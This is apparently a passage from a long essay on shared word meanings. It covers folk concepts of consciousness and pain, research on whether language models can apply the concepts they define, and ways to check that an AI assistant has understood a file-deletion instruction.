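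Critch remembers about thirty of these conversations and sorts them into 17 answers. He doesn't recall hearing any of them from more than about three people. Some said that consciousness was the mind's ability to examine itself. Others said that it was a sense of purpose, the experience of pleasure and pain, the feeling of being awake, or knowing where one's limbs are. One person said it was the sense of balance that people lose when they are dizzy. If we take his rough counts at face value, two of these people picked at random would have given the same answer about 3% of the time. He told most of them what others had said, and over 80% seemed surprised, as we would expect from the experiment on penguins and seals.

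Critch calls the study extremely informal. He took few notes, worked alone and reported from memory years later, and he suspects that he remembers an answer better if more than one person gave it. People who enjoy discussing consciousness at parties may also have more unusual theories about it than others. Critch alone decided what counted as a separate answer. He lists "perception of perception", "awareness of awareness" and "introspection" separately, but another researcher might have combined them.

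Critch's method may also have created some of the variety. One reader, Matthew Barnett, was surprised that nobody had mentioned what it feels like to experience the world, and wondered whether Critch had translated such answers into something more concrete. "Experience" and "awareness" may be the closest that most people can get to saying what they have in common. Critch asked people to go beyond those words, and they may have responded with theories about the same thing, as doctors once did when they blamed malaria on bad air. Asking about specific cases would have helped to distinguish theories from meanings. For example, Critch could have asked the person who chose the sense of balance whether a dizzy man is less conscious than a steady one. If she had said "no", her original answer would probably have been a guess about how consciousness works, not what she meant by the word.

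Critch thinks people use "consciousness" for whatever inner experience they value for its own sake. He remembers only one person who did not call it valuable. This would explain why so many people agree that conscious beings deserve protection and so few agree on what consciousness is. He uses "conflationary alliance" for a group that holds together because its members understand a key word differently. Two people might sign the same petition to protect conscious animals, one thinking of pleasure and pain and the other of self-examination, and not notice the difference until somebody asks whether fish are conscious. D'Ambrosio described the same merely verbal agreement about "democracy". Critch supports the idea with invented conversations rather than data, but his remedy is sensible even if such alliances are rare. When a discussion gets stuck on "consciousness", he asks people to talk about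 "intrinsically valued cognition" or "formidable intelligence" instead.

### Unfelt pains and a robot that sees red

Behavioural tests have found differences in meaning that definitions didn't reveal, even for "pain". Most philosophers and pain scientists hold that a pain is a feeling, so nobody can have a pain without feeling it, and many assume that everyone else thinks so too. Reuter and Justin Sytsma told people about soldiers who are seriously injured but say during the battle that they feel no pain, then asked whether such a soldier has a pain that he doesn't feel or has no pain. About 70% chose the unfelt pain. In another study, 65% said that a woman who seems to feel a pain in her ankle after taking an antidepressant might be hallucinating it.

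Reuter and Sytsma conclude that most people think of pain as something in the body, which a person can fail to notice. Other researchers reply that people's answers depend heavily on context, and that "pain" may have more than one ordinary sense. Either way, a doctor and a patient could agree for years about headaches and burns without discovering that they would disagree about whether a wounded soldier who notices nothing during battle is in pain.

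Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, applied the same kind of test to experience in general. Philosophers treat seeing red and feeling pain as two obvious examples of phenomenal consciousness. If this grouping is obvious to everyone, people who think that a simple robot has no experiences should deny both that it sees red and that it feels pain. Participants read about Jimmy, a robot with a camera, wheels and two grasping arms. In one version, Jimmy picks out a red box from boxes of other colours and puts it in front of a door. In another, the red box gives him an electric shock and he does not try to move it again. Participants rated whether Jimmy saw red in the first version, or felt pain in the second, on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes").

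On a scale where 4 meant "not sure", people without philosophical training mostly said that the robot Jimmy saw red (average 5.15) and denied that he felt pain (2.54). Participants with a background in philosophy averaged 3.48 for seeing red, which is close enough to 4 to suggest that they weren't unanimous. Later studies have repeated the main result. Sytsma and Machery conclude that ordinary people do not share the philosophers' concept of conscious experience. They first suggested that people group states by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. Sytsma later dropped this for the view that people think of colours as belonging to objects and pains as belonging to parts of the body. On this view, a robot with a camera could detect the red of the box but couldn't feel pain, because it has no flesh.

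Critics reply that "see red" is ambiguous. It can mean having a visual experience, or only picking up information about colour, as a camera does. If laypeople meant only that the robot Jimmy picked up the information, their answers don't show whether they recognise the experience. Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols tested this by letting people choose among several statements, such as that it "detected green" or "identified the green box". Only 28% chose "Jimmy saw green". But Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, notes that only 57% of participants said that Timmy, a human student doing the same task, saw green, and only half said that he detected it. Something about the list apparently discouraged people from choosing true statements.

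When Sytsma repeated the study with more people and a blue box, 42% said that Jimmy saw blue. When he changed the statement to "Jimmy saw the blue box", slightly more than half agreed. This shows that the original 28% was too low, but it doesn't resolve the objection that the wording is ambiguous, since people can take "saw the blue box" to be about information at least as easily as "saw blue". In a further study, Sytsma and Ozdemir asked whether Jimmy "experienced red" and got about the same ratings as for "saw red". This responds better to the objection, though Reuter cites evidence that "experience" also means something different in everyday conversation than it does in philosophy.

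Researchers could instead teach participants what they mean, but then they would not be measuring the concept people already had. In *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Peressini (2014) found that laypeople have a conception of the qualities of experience, although a more physical one than philosophers have. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, reports the objection that Peressini had told his participants how to understand "experiencer", so he may have measured how they used a new concept. In *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, Sytsma (2018) also maintains that Peressini's data do not undermine the original conclusion.

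Wyrwa thinks the question is still open, because one or two states are too few to show how people group all of them. A proper test would cover every kind of state that philosophers call phenomenal, including sounds, smells, images and thoughts, as well as mental states they don't call phenomenal. Studies with longer lists have given mixed results. In one that Reuter describes, people rated many abilities of a single being, such as a beetle or a robot. Their ratings fell into three groups, centred on the body, social emotions and thought. Seeing was grouped with remembering and choosing rather than with pain. But other studies found that people group dreaming and vivid imagining more closely with feeling pain. Perhaps people recognise what these states have in common only when they think about what goes on inside somebody, not about a box in front of a robot.

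### Defining consciousness by examples

Schwitzgebel proposes to define phenomenal consciousness by example, without using a synonym or a theory. He lists states that are conscious and things that are not, and lets the reader work out the difference. His positive examples include seeing the page in front of you, running "Happy Birthday" through your head, sudden fear after a near-accident on the road, thinking "what a jerk!" about someone, and dreams. His negative examples include absorbing fats in the intestine, releasing growth hormone, and some mental states, such as an intention to stop for lunch at 11:45 when one is not thinking about it. Phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious feature, in everyday psychological terms, that all the positive examples have and all the negative ones lack.

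Schwitzgebel's definition is useful because it excludes some candidate meanings without requiring anybody to analyse the word. It rules out several of the answers that Critch collected, if people meant them as definitions. Consciousness can't be the feeling of being awake, because dreams are among the positive examples, and it can't be the sense of balance, because imagining a tune is also a positive example and doesn't involve balance. Schwitzgebel leaves controversial cases off his lists of positive and negative examples because he wants the definition to leave them open. These include whether people constantly feel their feet in their shoes and whether a snail feels anything when someone touches its eyestalk.

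Any list of examples fits more than one feature. Schwitzgebel's positive examples all fit "conscious", but they also fit "conscious and within 30 miles of the Earth's surface". He compares this problem to quus and asks readers not to be too clever. When he draws rectangles for his eight-year-old daughter with a blue pen, he trusts her not to conclude that red figures can't be rectangles. This reply again relies on shared human biases, and it works well against far-fetched alternatives but less well against plausible ones. Schwitzgebel admits that if people can be conscious of things outside their attention, his examples fit "conscious" and "conscious and attended to" equally well. He says he means "conscious" because it leaves more questions open, and he thinks it is also the more obvious reading.

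His definition therefore assumes that the positive examples share one obvious feature, and he recognises that it would fail if they didn't. Sytsma and Machery's results give some reason to doubt that they do, since many laypeople did not treat seeing red like feeling pain. But their participants were judging a robot, whereas Schwitzgebel asks readers to attend to their own experiences, where the shared feature should be easiest to notice. In *A dialogue with Ordinary Person Keith*, a comment on a later round of this debate, Downes says that people asked what their experiences have in common have no real answer, because seeing blue is just seeing blue. This objection is weaker than it sounds because, as Schwitzgebel points out, most people couldn't define "furniture" either, though they can sort furniture from other things. A better test would be to show people his examples and see whether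 they sort new ones the same way. It wouldn't matter if the examples taught them how to use the term, because the aim is to give people a shared meaning, not to discover what they meant before.

Frankish agrees that Schwitzgebel's positive examples are real states and that they may share a feature, but he denies that phenomenal consciousness exists. As an illusionist, he thinks experiences only seem to have special qualities, such as the felt awfulness of pain, because people's brains represent their own activity in a simplified and misleading way when they look inward. He thinks the feature the examples share is whatever disposes us to judge, wrongly, that they have phenomenal qualities. He praises Schwitzgebel for describing neutrally what a theory of consciousness has to explain, but says the definition is so innocent that an illusionist can accept it.

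Schwitzgebel and Frankish could pass both checks, agreeing on the definition and on every example, even though Schwitzgebel says that phenomenal consciousness exists and Frankish says that it doesn't. Part of their disagreement is about the word. Frankish denies the existence of something private, indescribable and beyond physical explanation, and Schwitzgebel's best guess is that experiences in general don't have to have those properties either. If they used "consciousness₁" for the neutral idea, which doesn't require those properties, and "consciousness₂" for the idea that does, they would both say that the first exists, and they might both doubt the second.

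Schwitzgebel and Frankish would still disagree, though. Schwitzgebel objects that he can't mean a disposition to make judgements about one's experience by "conscious", because he can wonder whether a snail is conscious even though it presumably makes no such judgements. Frankish could answer that we might be able to wonder about this only because we don't yet understand our own concept. By agreeing on examples first, they reached a disagreement they can state clearly, which is more than exchanging synonyms would have achieved.

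### Fluent talk about feelings

People have similar bodies and nervous systems, so if Tom says that his tooth aches, Ines has good reason to think that he feels something like what she feels when she says it. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including descriptions of toothache, grief and the smell of coffee. They can therefore use "pain" and "what it is like" much as people do, whether or not they have any experiences. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem. A system that has learned from human behaviour can meet the criteria that people use to recognise feelings in one another just by reproducing that behaviour, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

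A model's fluent talk about its feelings is therefore weak evidence that it has any. If it would produce the same sentences whether or not it had feelings, hearing them should not change our estimate of whether it does, just as Tom's verdicts on green things could not show Ines whether he meant green or grue. The sentences also don't show that the model has no feelings. If a system had never encountered human talk about experience and began to describe experiences anyway, its descriptions would be much harder to explain without supposing that it had them.

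Whether a model means what we mean by "pain" is a separate question from whether it feels pain. Somebody who has never had a migraine can use the word "migraine" correctly, understand a friend who has one and defer to a neurologist about doubtful cases. If people can share a word's public meaning without having the experience, a model might share the public meaning of "pain", and we would still not know whether it feels any.

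## How language models state and apply meanings

Someone who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one, so teachers often take a good explanation as a sign of understanding. Language models, however, sometimes explain a concept correctly but fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme. It did so clearly and correctly, but then produced words that did not rhyme where they should have. When the researchers asked about its attempt, it seemed to recognise that the words did not rhyme.

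### Keystones

A short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in fairly predictable ways. If a student thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables instead of five, seven and five, she will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can reveal the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 or 0 to every relevant piece of text, such as a poem or a proposed definition, depending on whether it counts as valid under that interpretation. One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might actually have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that, for every f in F_h,

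if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

Only a person with the right interpretation can answer every question in a keystone correctly.

Suppose people make only two mistakes about haiku. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku. We could then test people with two poems, one 5-7-5 and one 4-4-4. People who make the first mistake will reject both, and people who make the second will accept both. Anyone who accepts the first poem and rejects the second must have the right interpretation, so the two poems are a keystone.

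A language model might have an interpretation that no person would have. For example, it might accept 5-7-5 poems only if the first line has an even number of letters. If the first of our two poems meets this condition, the model will pass the test and then reject half of all real haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that keystones designed for people are valid tests of models if the set of interpretations that models might have, F_l, is the same as F_h. It would be enough for every interpretation in F_l to be in F_h.

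The rule about even letters resembles quus, Kripke's strange alternative to addition. People share biases that give us good reason to dismiss quus when we talk to each other. A model learned language differently, so we have less reason to dismiss strange interpretations in its case. But the framework shows only that such interpretations are possible, and we need experiments to find out whether models have them.

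The framework also gives no way to prove that a set of questions is a keystone, even for people. In their main test, Mancoridis and colleagues treat a correct definition as a keystone on its own, because we trust that someone who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. But students can memorise definitions that they can't use, and many of the patients who could state the instruction on a medicine label could not show how many tablets to take. A model that can state a meaning but not apply it may therefore be misunderstanding the concept much as some people do.

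### Thirty-two concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked each model to define every concept and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then gave the models three kinds of task and counted only the answers about concepts that the model had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
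|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generating | Write an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Complete a haiku with a missing section | 0.40 | 40% |

The first failure rate looks the highest only because the researchers doubled it so that guessing would score 1. Someone who guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong. The researchers did not double the other two rates, since guessing would hardly ever produce a valid haiku.

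Doubling also makes the first figure easier to compare with Cohen's kappa. If half of the cases are examples of the concept and half are not, as they were for the literary techniques and game theory, kappa equals 1 minus the doubled error rate. A doubled rate of 0.55 would correspond to a kappa of 0.45. That is close to the level of agreement between clinicians on schizophrenia in the DSM-5 trials, although kappas from different sets of cases are not strictly comparable.

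Individual results differ widely from the averages. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when it invented examples of psychological biases, whereas Gemini 2.0 failed every time it constructed an example in game theory. Each model constructed only one example per concept, so results like these are based on about ten answers. The editing average mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 answers.

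Some of the failures may have little to do with understanding the concept. One task in game theory was to write a table of payoffs for two players, each with three possible actions, that had exactly the required number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and never used the same number twice. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. A person could understand Pareto optimality and still make a mistake in the table.

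For the psychological biases, the models had to classify posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In one, a young man worries because his girlfriend never lets him see her phone. Three psychologists read a definition of "naive cynicism", the tendency to assume that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own, and decided whether he showed it. The researchers counted the majority verdict as correct. Some of these posts are surely borderline, and a model might disagree with the majority on them just as one of the psychologists might. The models made more classification errors in this domain than in any other, getting between 31% and 41% of their answers wrong. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, got 41% wrong here but only 9% in game theory, where the definitions are exact.

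The test would be more informative if people had taken it too. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, such as the failed rhyme, but they do not report human scores. More than half of the biologists surveyed about "behaviour" contradicted a general statement they had accepted, so we shouldn't assume that people would score close to zero.

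The researchers considered whether one definition is too weak a keystone. In a simulation, they required a model to define a concept and classify several examples correctly, then checked whether it could answer ten more classification questions. The stricter keystone improved the results only modestly. However, answering all ten correctly is a demanding standard, since a model that gets 95% of such questions right would do so only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

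### Models as judges of their own answers

A model that fails to apply its own definition might have a slightly wrong but consistent idea of the concept, or its answers might not fit any single idea. To tell which, Mancoridis and colleagues prompted nine models to produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They then showed each model its own answers in a new conversation and asked whether they were examples of the concept. If a model's idea is consistent, its judgements should match its original labels even if the idea is wrong.

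On average, the models disagreed with themselves 11% of the time. The incoherence score is twice this rate, so the average score was 0.22. Individual models scored from 0.03 (o3-mini) to 0.64 (GPT-4o), and the three models that reason at length before answering all scored below the average.

The researchers built a second, automated test based on the same idea. They took questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and kept those that a model answered correctly. The model then wrote five new questions on the same concept and answered them. It also wrote a version of each answer with a subtle mistake. The same model then graded the answers without being told which ones were altered. If it understood the concept, it should accept its original answers and reject the altered ones.

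For instance, one model correctly answered a question about second cousins and then wrote a new question in which one person's father and another person's mother have grandfathers who were brothers. The model correctly answered that the two people are third cousins, but then graded this answer as wrong.

The grade differed from what it should have been 31% of the time, which the researchers double and report as 0.62. They call this a lower bound on misunderstanding. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, but when it accepts a wrong answer that it had offered as correct, the test does not detect the mistake.

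This argument shows that something went wrong in each case, but it may not have been the model's grasp of the concept. Under the grading instructions, an answer was accepted only if all its reasoning was correct, so a slip in arithmetic could fail an answer about economics. A model might also try to make an answer wrong, fail, and then correctly accept the changed answer. If both tests measured how well a model understands concepts, we would also expect them to rank the models in roughly the same order. But Claude 3.5 had the second-highest incoherence score and the lowest rate of misunderstanding on the automated test, while o3-mini had the lowest incoherence score and an above-average rate of misunderstanding.

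Even perfect consistency would prove little. Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, tested seven models on a task based on a board game. Each model is given a hidden pair of objects, such as a grapefruit and a tap, and has to communicate it by choosing one phrase from a fixed list. "About the size of a football" describes this pair best but also fits many other objects the listener has to consider. "About the size of a chicken egg" fits the pair less well but rules out more of the alternatives. Huynh could calculate exactly how well each phrase described the pair and distinguished it from others.

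Huynh scored the choices in three ways, which gave 21 combinations of model and scoring rule. In all 21, the model's choices depended reliably on which pair it had to communicate, which testers often take as evidence that a model is doing the task. In eight, however, the choices were no better than random on the scale the task was designed to measure, so the models were responding to something else about the objects. Huynh has not yet collected results from people, so we don't know how many people would do better.

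### Whether newer models have the same problem

The seven models tested on 32 concepts date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same test on newer models. Other experiments have examined parts of the problem, with mixed results.

Language models seem to apply a term well when given its definition. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025), models sorted texts under labels, sometimes with the labels' definitions swapped. When a definition conflicted with what a model had learned about the label, most models followed the definition, although one small model, Phi-3, hardly responded to changes in the definitions' quality. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) used 1,244 questions that gave an ordinary word a new meaning. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra rarely failed to apply the new meaning, though they could go wrong when a document's special definition was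 missing. Following a definition in the prompt is probably easier than using one from memory to write a poem or a table of payoffs.

Models show a related gap on questions about people's minds. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models identify a character's mental state with how well they use it to predict or judge what the character does. On one set of questions, a Llama model identified the mental state 99.4% of the time but got 27.5% of the applied questions right. The gap was at least 21 percentage points for every model on that set, but at most 8.5 points on another. The gap depends so much on the questions that a single figure for it would mean little.

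The meaning a model states also depends on how researchers ask for it. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 listed properties of abstract concepts, and their lists differed considerably from people's. But the models could rate the same kinds of words for sensation, emotion and social content when researchers named these dimensions. People also seem to recognise the features they rely on more easily than they recall them, so a free definition may be an incomplete record of how a person or a model uses a word.

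*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that the gap between stating and applying comes from how the models are built, so more training of the same kind would not remove it. On this view, a model learns to explain a procedure, such as comparing two decimals, separately from learning to carry it out, because it learns both by completing patterns in text and nothing forces the two to match. This explanation fits GPT-4o's trouble with rhyme. It fits less well with the low incoherence scores of the models that reason before they answer, since writing out a rule and then following it is one way to connect an explanation with an action.

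### The counterexample game

So far, the models' definitions were mostly correct, but the models had trouble using them. Another question is whether models can use cases to improve a definition, as Ines and Tom might when they argue about whether chess is a sport. Philosophy students sometimes play a game in which one proposes a definition, another looks for a counterexample, and the first tries to repair the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it.

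The games began with simple definitions of ten nouns and ten verbs, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One copy of a model described a realistic case that the definition got wrong, and another copy, instructed not to merely list exceptions, revised the definition. In the longest games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. In other games, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, played against itself for ten rounds. Opus 4.5 also judged the results.

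Over 50 rounds, the definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of their accuracy rose modestly in the first two rounds and then stopped rising, while its ratings of their conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. Many of the longer definitions resembled lists of special cases, despite the instructions. Showing the models all the earlier counterexamples and repairs made little difference.

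The counterexamples also got worse, with Opus accepting 48% of them as valid at the start and 9% by the end. Some decline is natural because better definitions should be harder to attack, but if that were the whole explanation, their accuracy ratings should have kept rising. It seems more likely that the models soon ran out of good objections and kept raising bad ones, which other models then tried to accommodate. For example, one definition of "neighbour" required close proximity, and a bad objection to it described a rural family whose nearest neighbour lived two miles away. Opus and the human judges rejected the objection because two miles can be close in the countryside.

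Drucker and Mahowald compared Opus's verdicts on 60 counterexamples with those of five people trained in philosophy or linguistics, including themselves. The people accepted 32% of the counterexamples on average, while Opus accepted 60%. In nearly all disagreements between a person and Opus, Opus had accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. The figures of 48% and 9% are therefore probably too high.

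The human judges did not agree closely with one another either. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the counterexamples, with kappas from 0.10 to 0.38. The kappas are low partly because the judges rejected most counterexamples, which makes chance agreement high. Two people who each accept 32% at random would agree 56% of the time. Opus agreed with the majority verdict (kappa 0.42) about as well as the judges agreed with each other.

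Some of their disagreements were about the cases and others about the definitions. All five accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun". But four of them said that children's make-believe with no fixed rules was not a game, while Opus and the fifth person thought it could be. Another definition was that to accuse is "to say someone did something wrong". The case was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." One judge pointed out that the definition could mean either saying that someone did a thing that is in fact wrong, or saying that the thing was wrong. The mother's remark fits the first reading better, so whether it is a counterexample depends on how the definition is read.

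Some terms were easier to attack than others, fairly consistently across games. When Opus played itself, it judged 55% of the counterexamples to definitions of "neighbour" valid, but only 12% of those to definitions of "mistake". Some definitions also kept changing. The requirement that an expert understand principles, as well as know facts, was added and dropped about four times in a typical game. This might mean that "expert" has no stable definition, or just that each copy of the model fixed the latest problem without considering earlier ones.

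Philosophers have improved definitions over decades by the same method, but Drucker and Mahowald did not ask people to play 50 quick rounds, and people might do no better. The results suggest that a round or two of counterexamples is worth the effort for two parties who want to agree on a word. After that, each new clause may do more harm than good, because the parties also have to understand its words alike.

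### Teaching a model a new word

A language model has read many definitions of "friend", so it is hard to tell whether the definition it gives describes how it uses the word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* by giving a model a word that nobody had defined.

A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and adjusted only the numbers for that word. They left the rest of the model exactly as it was. For each new word, they prepared 2,100 examples in which a user asks a question and adds "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. If x is the request, y⁺ a reply that shows the intended behaviour and y⁻ the model's usual kind of reply, they looked for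 the embedding e that minimises the average loss

L(x, y⁺, y⁻; e)

In what Hewitt and colleagues call neologism learning, a language model learns a new word from its use, without seeing a definition. One word meant a single-sentence answer, for example, and another meant a wrong answer. The training loss is low if the word makes a response that fits its meaning likely, both in itself and compared with a response that doesn't fit.

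The researchers then asked Gemma what the new words meant. Its reply described the kind of answer they had trained to be wrong as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". This is a surprisingly good description, since its training had included only examples of such answers. But a model can produce a plausible description that is unrelated to its behaviour, so the researchers needed a way to test whether the two matched.

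Their test, plug-in evaluation, replaces the new word in the request with the model's description of it and checks whether the model still behaves in the same way. This is a practical version of the logicians' eliminability requirement, although it checks only whether the model's answers stay the same in one respect, such as length. The score is the share of the distance that the replacement covers between the model's ordinary behaviour and the behaviour in the training examples:

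score = (result − ordinary behaviour) / (training examples − ordinary behaviour)

The researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each word to get a full description, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction. The researchers also asked for synonyms and tested them one at a time.

| Intended behaviour | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
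| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the long definitions did nearly as well as the words themselves. Scores above 100%, where the behaviour was stronger than in the training examples, raise both averages a little. Capping these scores at 100% gives averages of about 90% for the words and 78% for the definitions. Most of the remaining difference comes from the word for using "like" a lot, which Gemma learned to follow but could not describe well. The word for long answers was the least successful because Gemma never fully learned it.

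A definition can score highly and still miss part of a word's meaning. The definition for wrong answers was to sound enthusiastic and slightly confused, or to reply with a random word or string of characters. Such replies are wrong, which explains the score of 127%. But someone who asks for a wrong answer normally expects something like "The capital of France is Lyon". The test measured only how wrong the replies were, so it could not distinguish these two meanings, just as Ruth and Karim's dozen sports could not distinguish theirs.

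The definitions may also not come purely from Gemma's own account of the words. The twelve questions included the request for an answer of the relevant kind, so Gemma's replies sometimes showed the behaviour as well as describing it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like". Gemini may have based its definition on how often the word appeared in Gemma's replies, rather than on Gemma's own explanation.

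The method can also name things for which people have no word. In another experiment, the researchers trained words for short answers, for answers with many numbers and for answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. The third kind is hard for people to recognise, let alone define. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when it had learned a word for them, but 28% of the time when it had only seen five examples in the prompt. It could also follow requests that combined the new words, although less reliably.

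### "Lack"

In an informal early experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word they had trained it to treat as meaning a single-sentence answer. One of its suggestions was "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. By the measure used for the other synonyms, that drop covers about 65% of the gap in length between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training examples.

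The added word was the only change to Gemma, so the model must have been disposed to treat "lack" this way before anyone noticed. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe and a lack answer, Gemma named three ingredients and added "Repeat". The effect also occurred in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never encountered the new word. Its median answer length fell from 37 sentences to 4 when the request included "lack".

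Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they have similar effects on models but to people they seem unrelated. Of Gemma's other synonyms, "unrivaled" made its answers somewhat more flattering, and "tiny" made them somewhat more wrong. Most of these effects were much weaker than those of the trained words. A person who received such an odd request might guess that something should be missing from the answer, which makes the effect of "lack" less mysterious. Both models come from Google, so it is unclear how many other models would respond to "lack" in the same way.

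Comparing definitions would probably not reveal this use of "lack". A model would presumably define the word correctly as the absence of something, and could use it correctly in a sentence about a lack of money. The difference appears only in response to a kind of request that people hardly ever make. If two models were tested on such requests, their answers would match, though neither would be using the word as English speakers do.

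## Checking that an AI system has understood an instruction

Leila has finished counting households, and her laptop is nearly full. She has an AI assistant that can manage her files, and she tells it to "delete the temporary files". She means the files in her project folder that programs created for their own use and no longer need, and she expects the assistant to move them to the recycle bin.

The assistant could interpret almost every word differently. It might delete anything with "temp" in its name, including "temp_june.csv", a table of June temperatures. It might delete every file ending in ".tmp", including "recovered.tmp", the only copy of work her word processor saved when it crashed. It might also take "the temporary files" to include Owen's files on a drive they share, and "delete" to mean erase permanently.

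Leila needs to know, before the assistant acts, that it will pick the right files on her laptop today. She doesn't need it to share her whole conception of a temporary file.

### Three checks on one instruction

Leila could begin by asking the system to paraphrase her instruction. She would learn almost nothing from a reply such as "I'll remove files that you only needed for a short time." A reply such as "I'll permanently erase every file ending in .tmp on your laptop and the shared drive" would reveal two mistakes she might not have thought to test for. But she might approve the part about ".tmp" because she has forgotten that "recovered.tmp" exists.

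She could instead name some files and ask whether the assistant would delete each one. This exposes a misreading only if it affects one of the files she names, and no list of files will show what the assistant means by "delete".

In a dry run, the assistant goes through the real files and lists the ones it would delete, without deleting any. Leila doesn't have to remember "recovered.tmp", because it will be on the list. She only has to notice it, which is easy among 12 files and hard among 4,000. The list also doesn't show which temporary files the assistant would miss.

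| Misreading | Paraphrase check | Test cases | Dry run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes anything with "temp" in its name | If the assistant states its rule | If she includes the temperature table | If she notices the table |
| Deletes every ".tmp" file | Probably not, as the rule sounds right | If she remembers "recovered.tmp" | If she notices "recovered.tmp" |
| Includes Owen's files | If the assistant states where it will look | If she includes one of his files | If she notices his files |
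| Erases files permanently | If the assistant states how it will delete them | No | Only if it also shows the commands |
| Misses temporary files with other endings | If she thinks of other endings | If she includes such a file | Only if it also lists what it would keep |

A paraphrase is best for finding mistakes about the whole task, and a dry run for finding mistakes about particular files. After a dry run, Leila can also have an ordinary program delete exactly the files she approved, so it no longer matters what the assistant means by "temporary". This doesn't work for a standing instruction, such as clearing out temporary files every Friday, because next month's files don't exist yet. She then has to rely on how the assistant will apply the word to files that neither of them has seen.

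### When the definition is missing

Suppose Leila's employer has a records policy that defines "temporary files" as anything that has been in a folder called "Holding" for 30 days. An assistant that sees only her instruction will probably use the ordinary meaning. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* examines whether models follow a special definition when they have it and what they do when they don't.

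When the prompt gave a word a new meaning, GPT-6 Astra followed it on 99.8% of items, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63%. Supplying a definition is therefore not enough with some models.

The researchers then invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and asked multiple-choice questions without giving the definitions. Models made the most mistakes on familiar words with new meanings:

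| Kind of word | GPT-6 Astra, wrong answers | DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented word | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Word with its usual meaning | 4.2% | 14.8% |

A model may have to work out an invented word's meaning from context, whereas a familiar word already suggests a meaning, which may not be the intended one. People have the same difficulty when a toxicologist uses "hazard" in a special sense.

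Leila could try to catch such mistakes by asking the assistant again or by asking how sure it is. The researchers tried both with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which at first answered 229 of 761 questions wrongly. When they asked ten more times, it repeated its wrong answer every time on 93 of the 229. A majority vote among the ten answers corrected only 38% of the original mistakes.

The researchers scored each warning sign by the probability that it is stronger for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one. A useless sign scores 0.5. For common words with new meanings, disagreement among the ten answers scored 0.56 and low stated confidence scored 0.46. Asking a second model is also a weaker check than it appears, because different models can get the same questions wrong. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra missed, compared with the 29% expected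 if their mistakes were unrelated.

Giving DeepSeek V4 Flash the original definition of a word raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%. When the model instead wrote its own explanation without seeing the source, and then answered with that explanation available, accuracy was 71%. The explanation corrected 86 mistakes but introduced 79. This resembles a paraphrase check in which nobody corrects the paraphrase. A model's restatement contains only the meaning the model already had, so it helps only if somebody who knows the intended meaning reads it.

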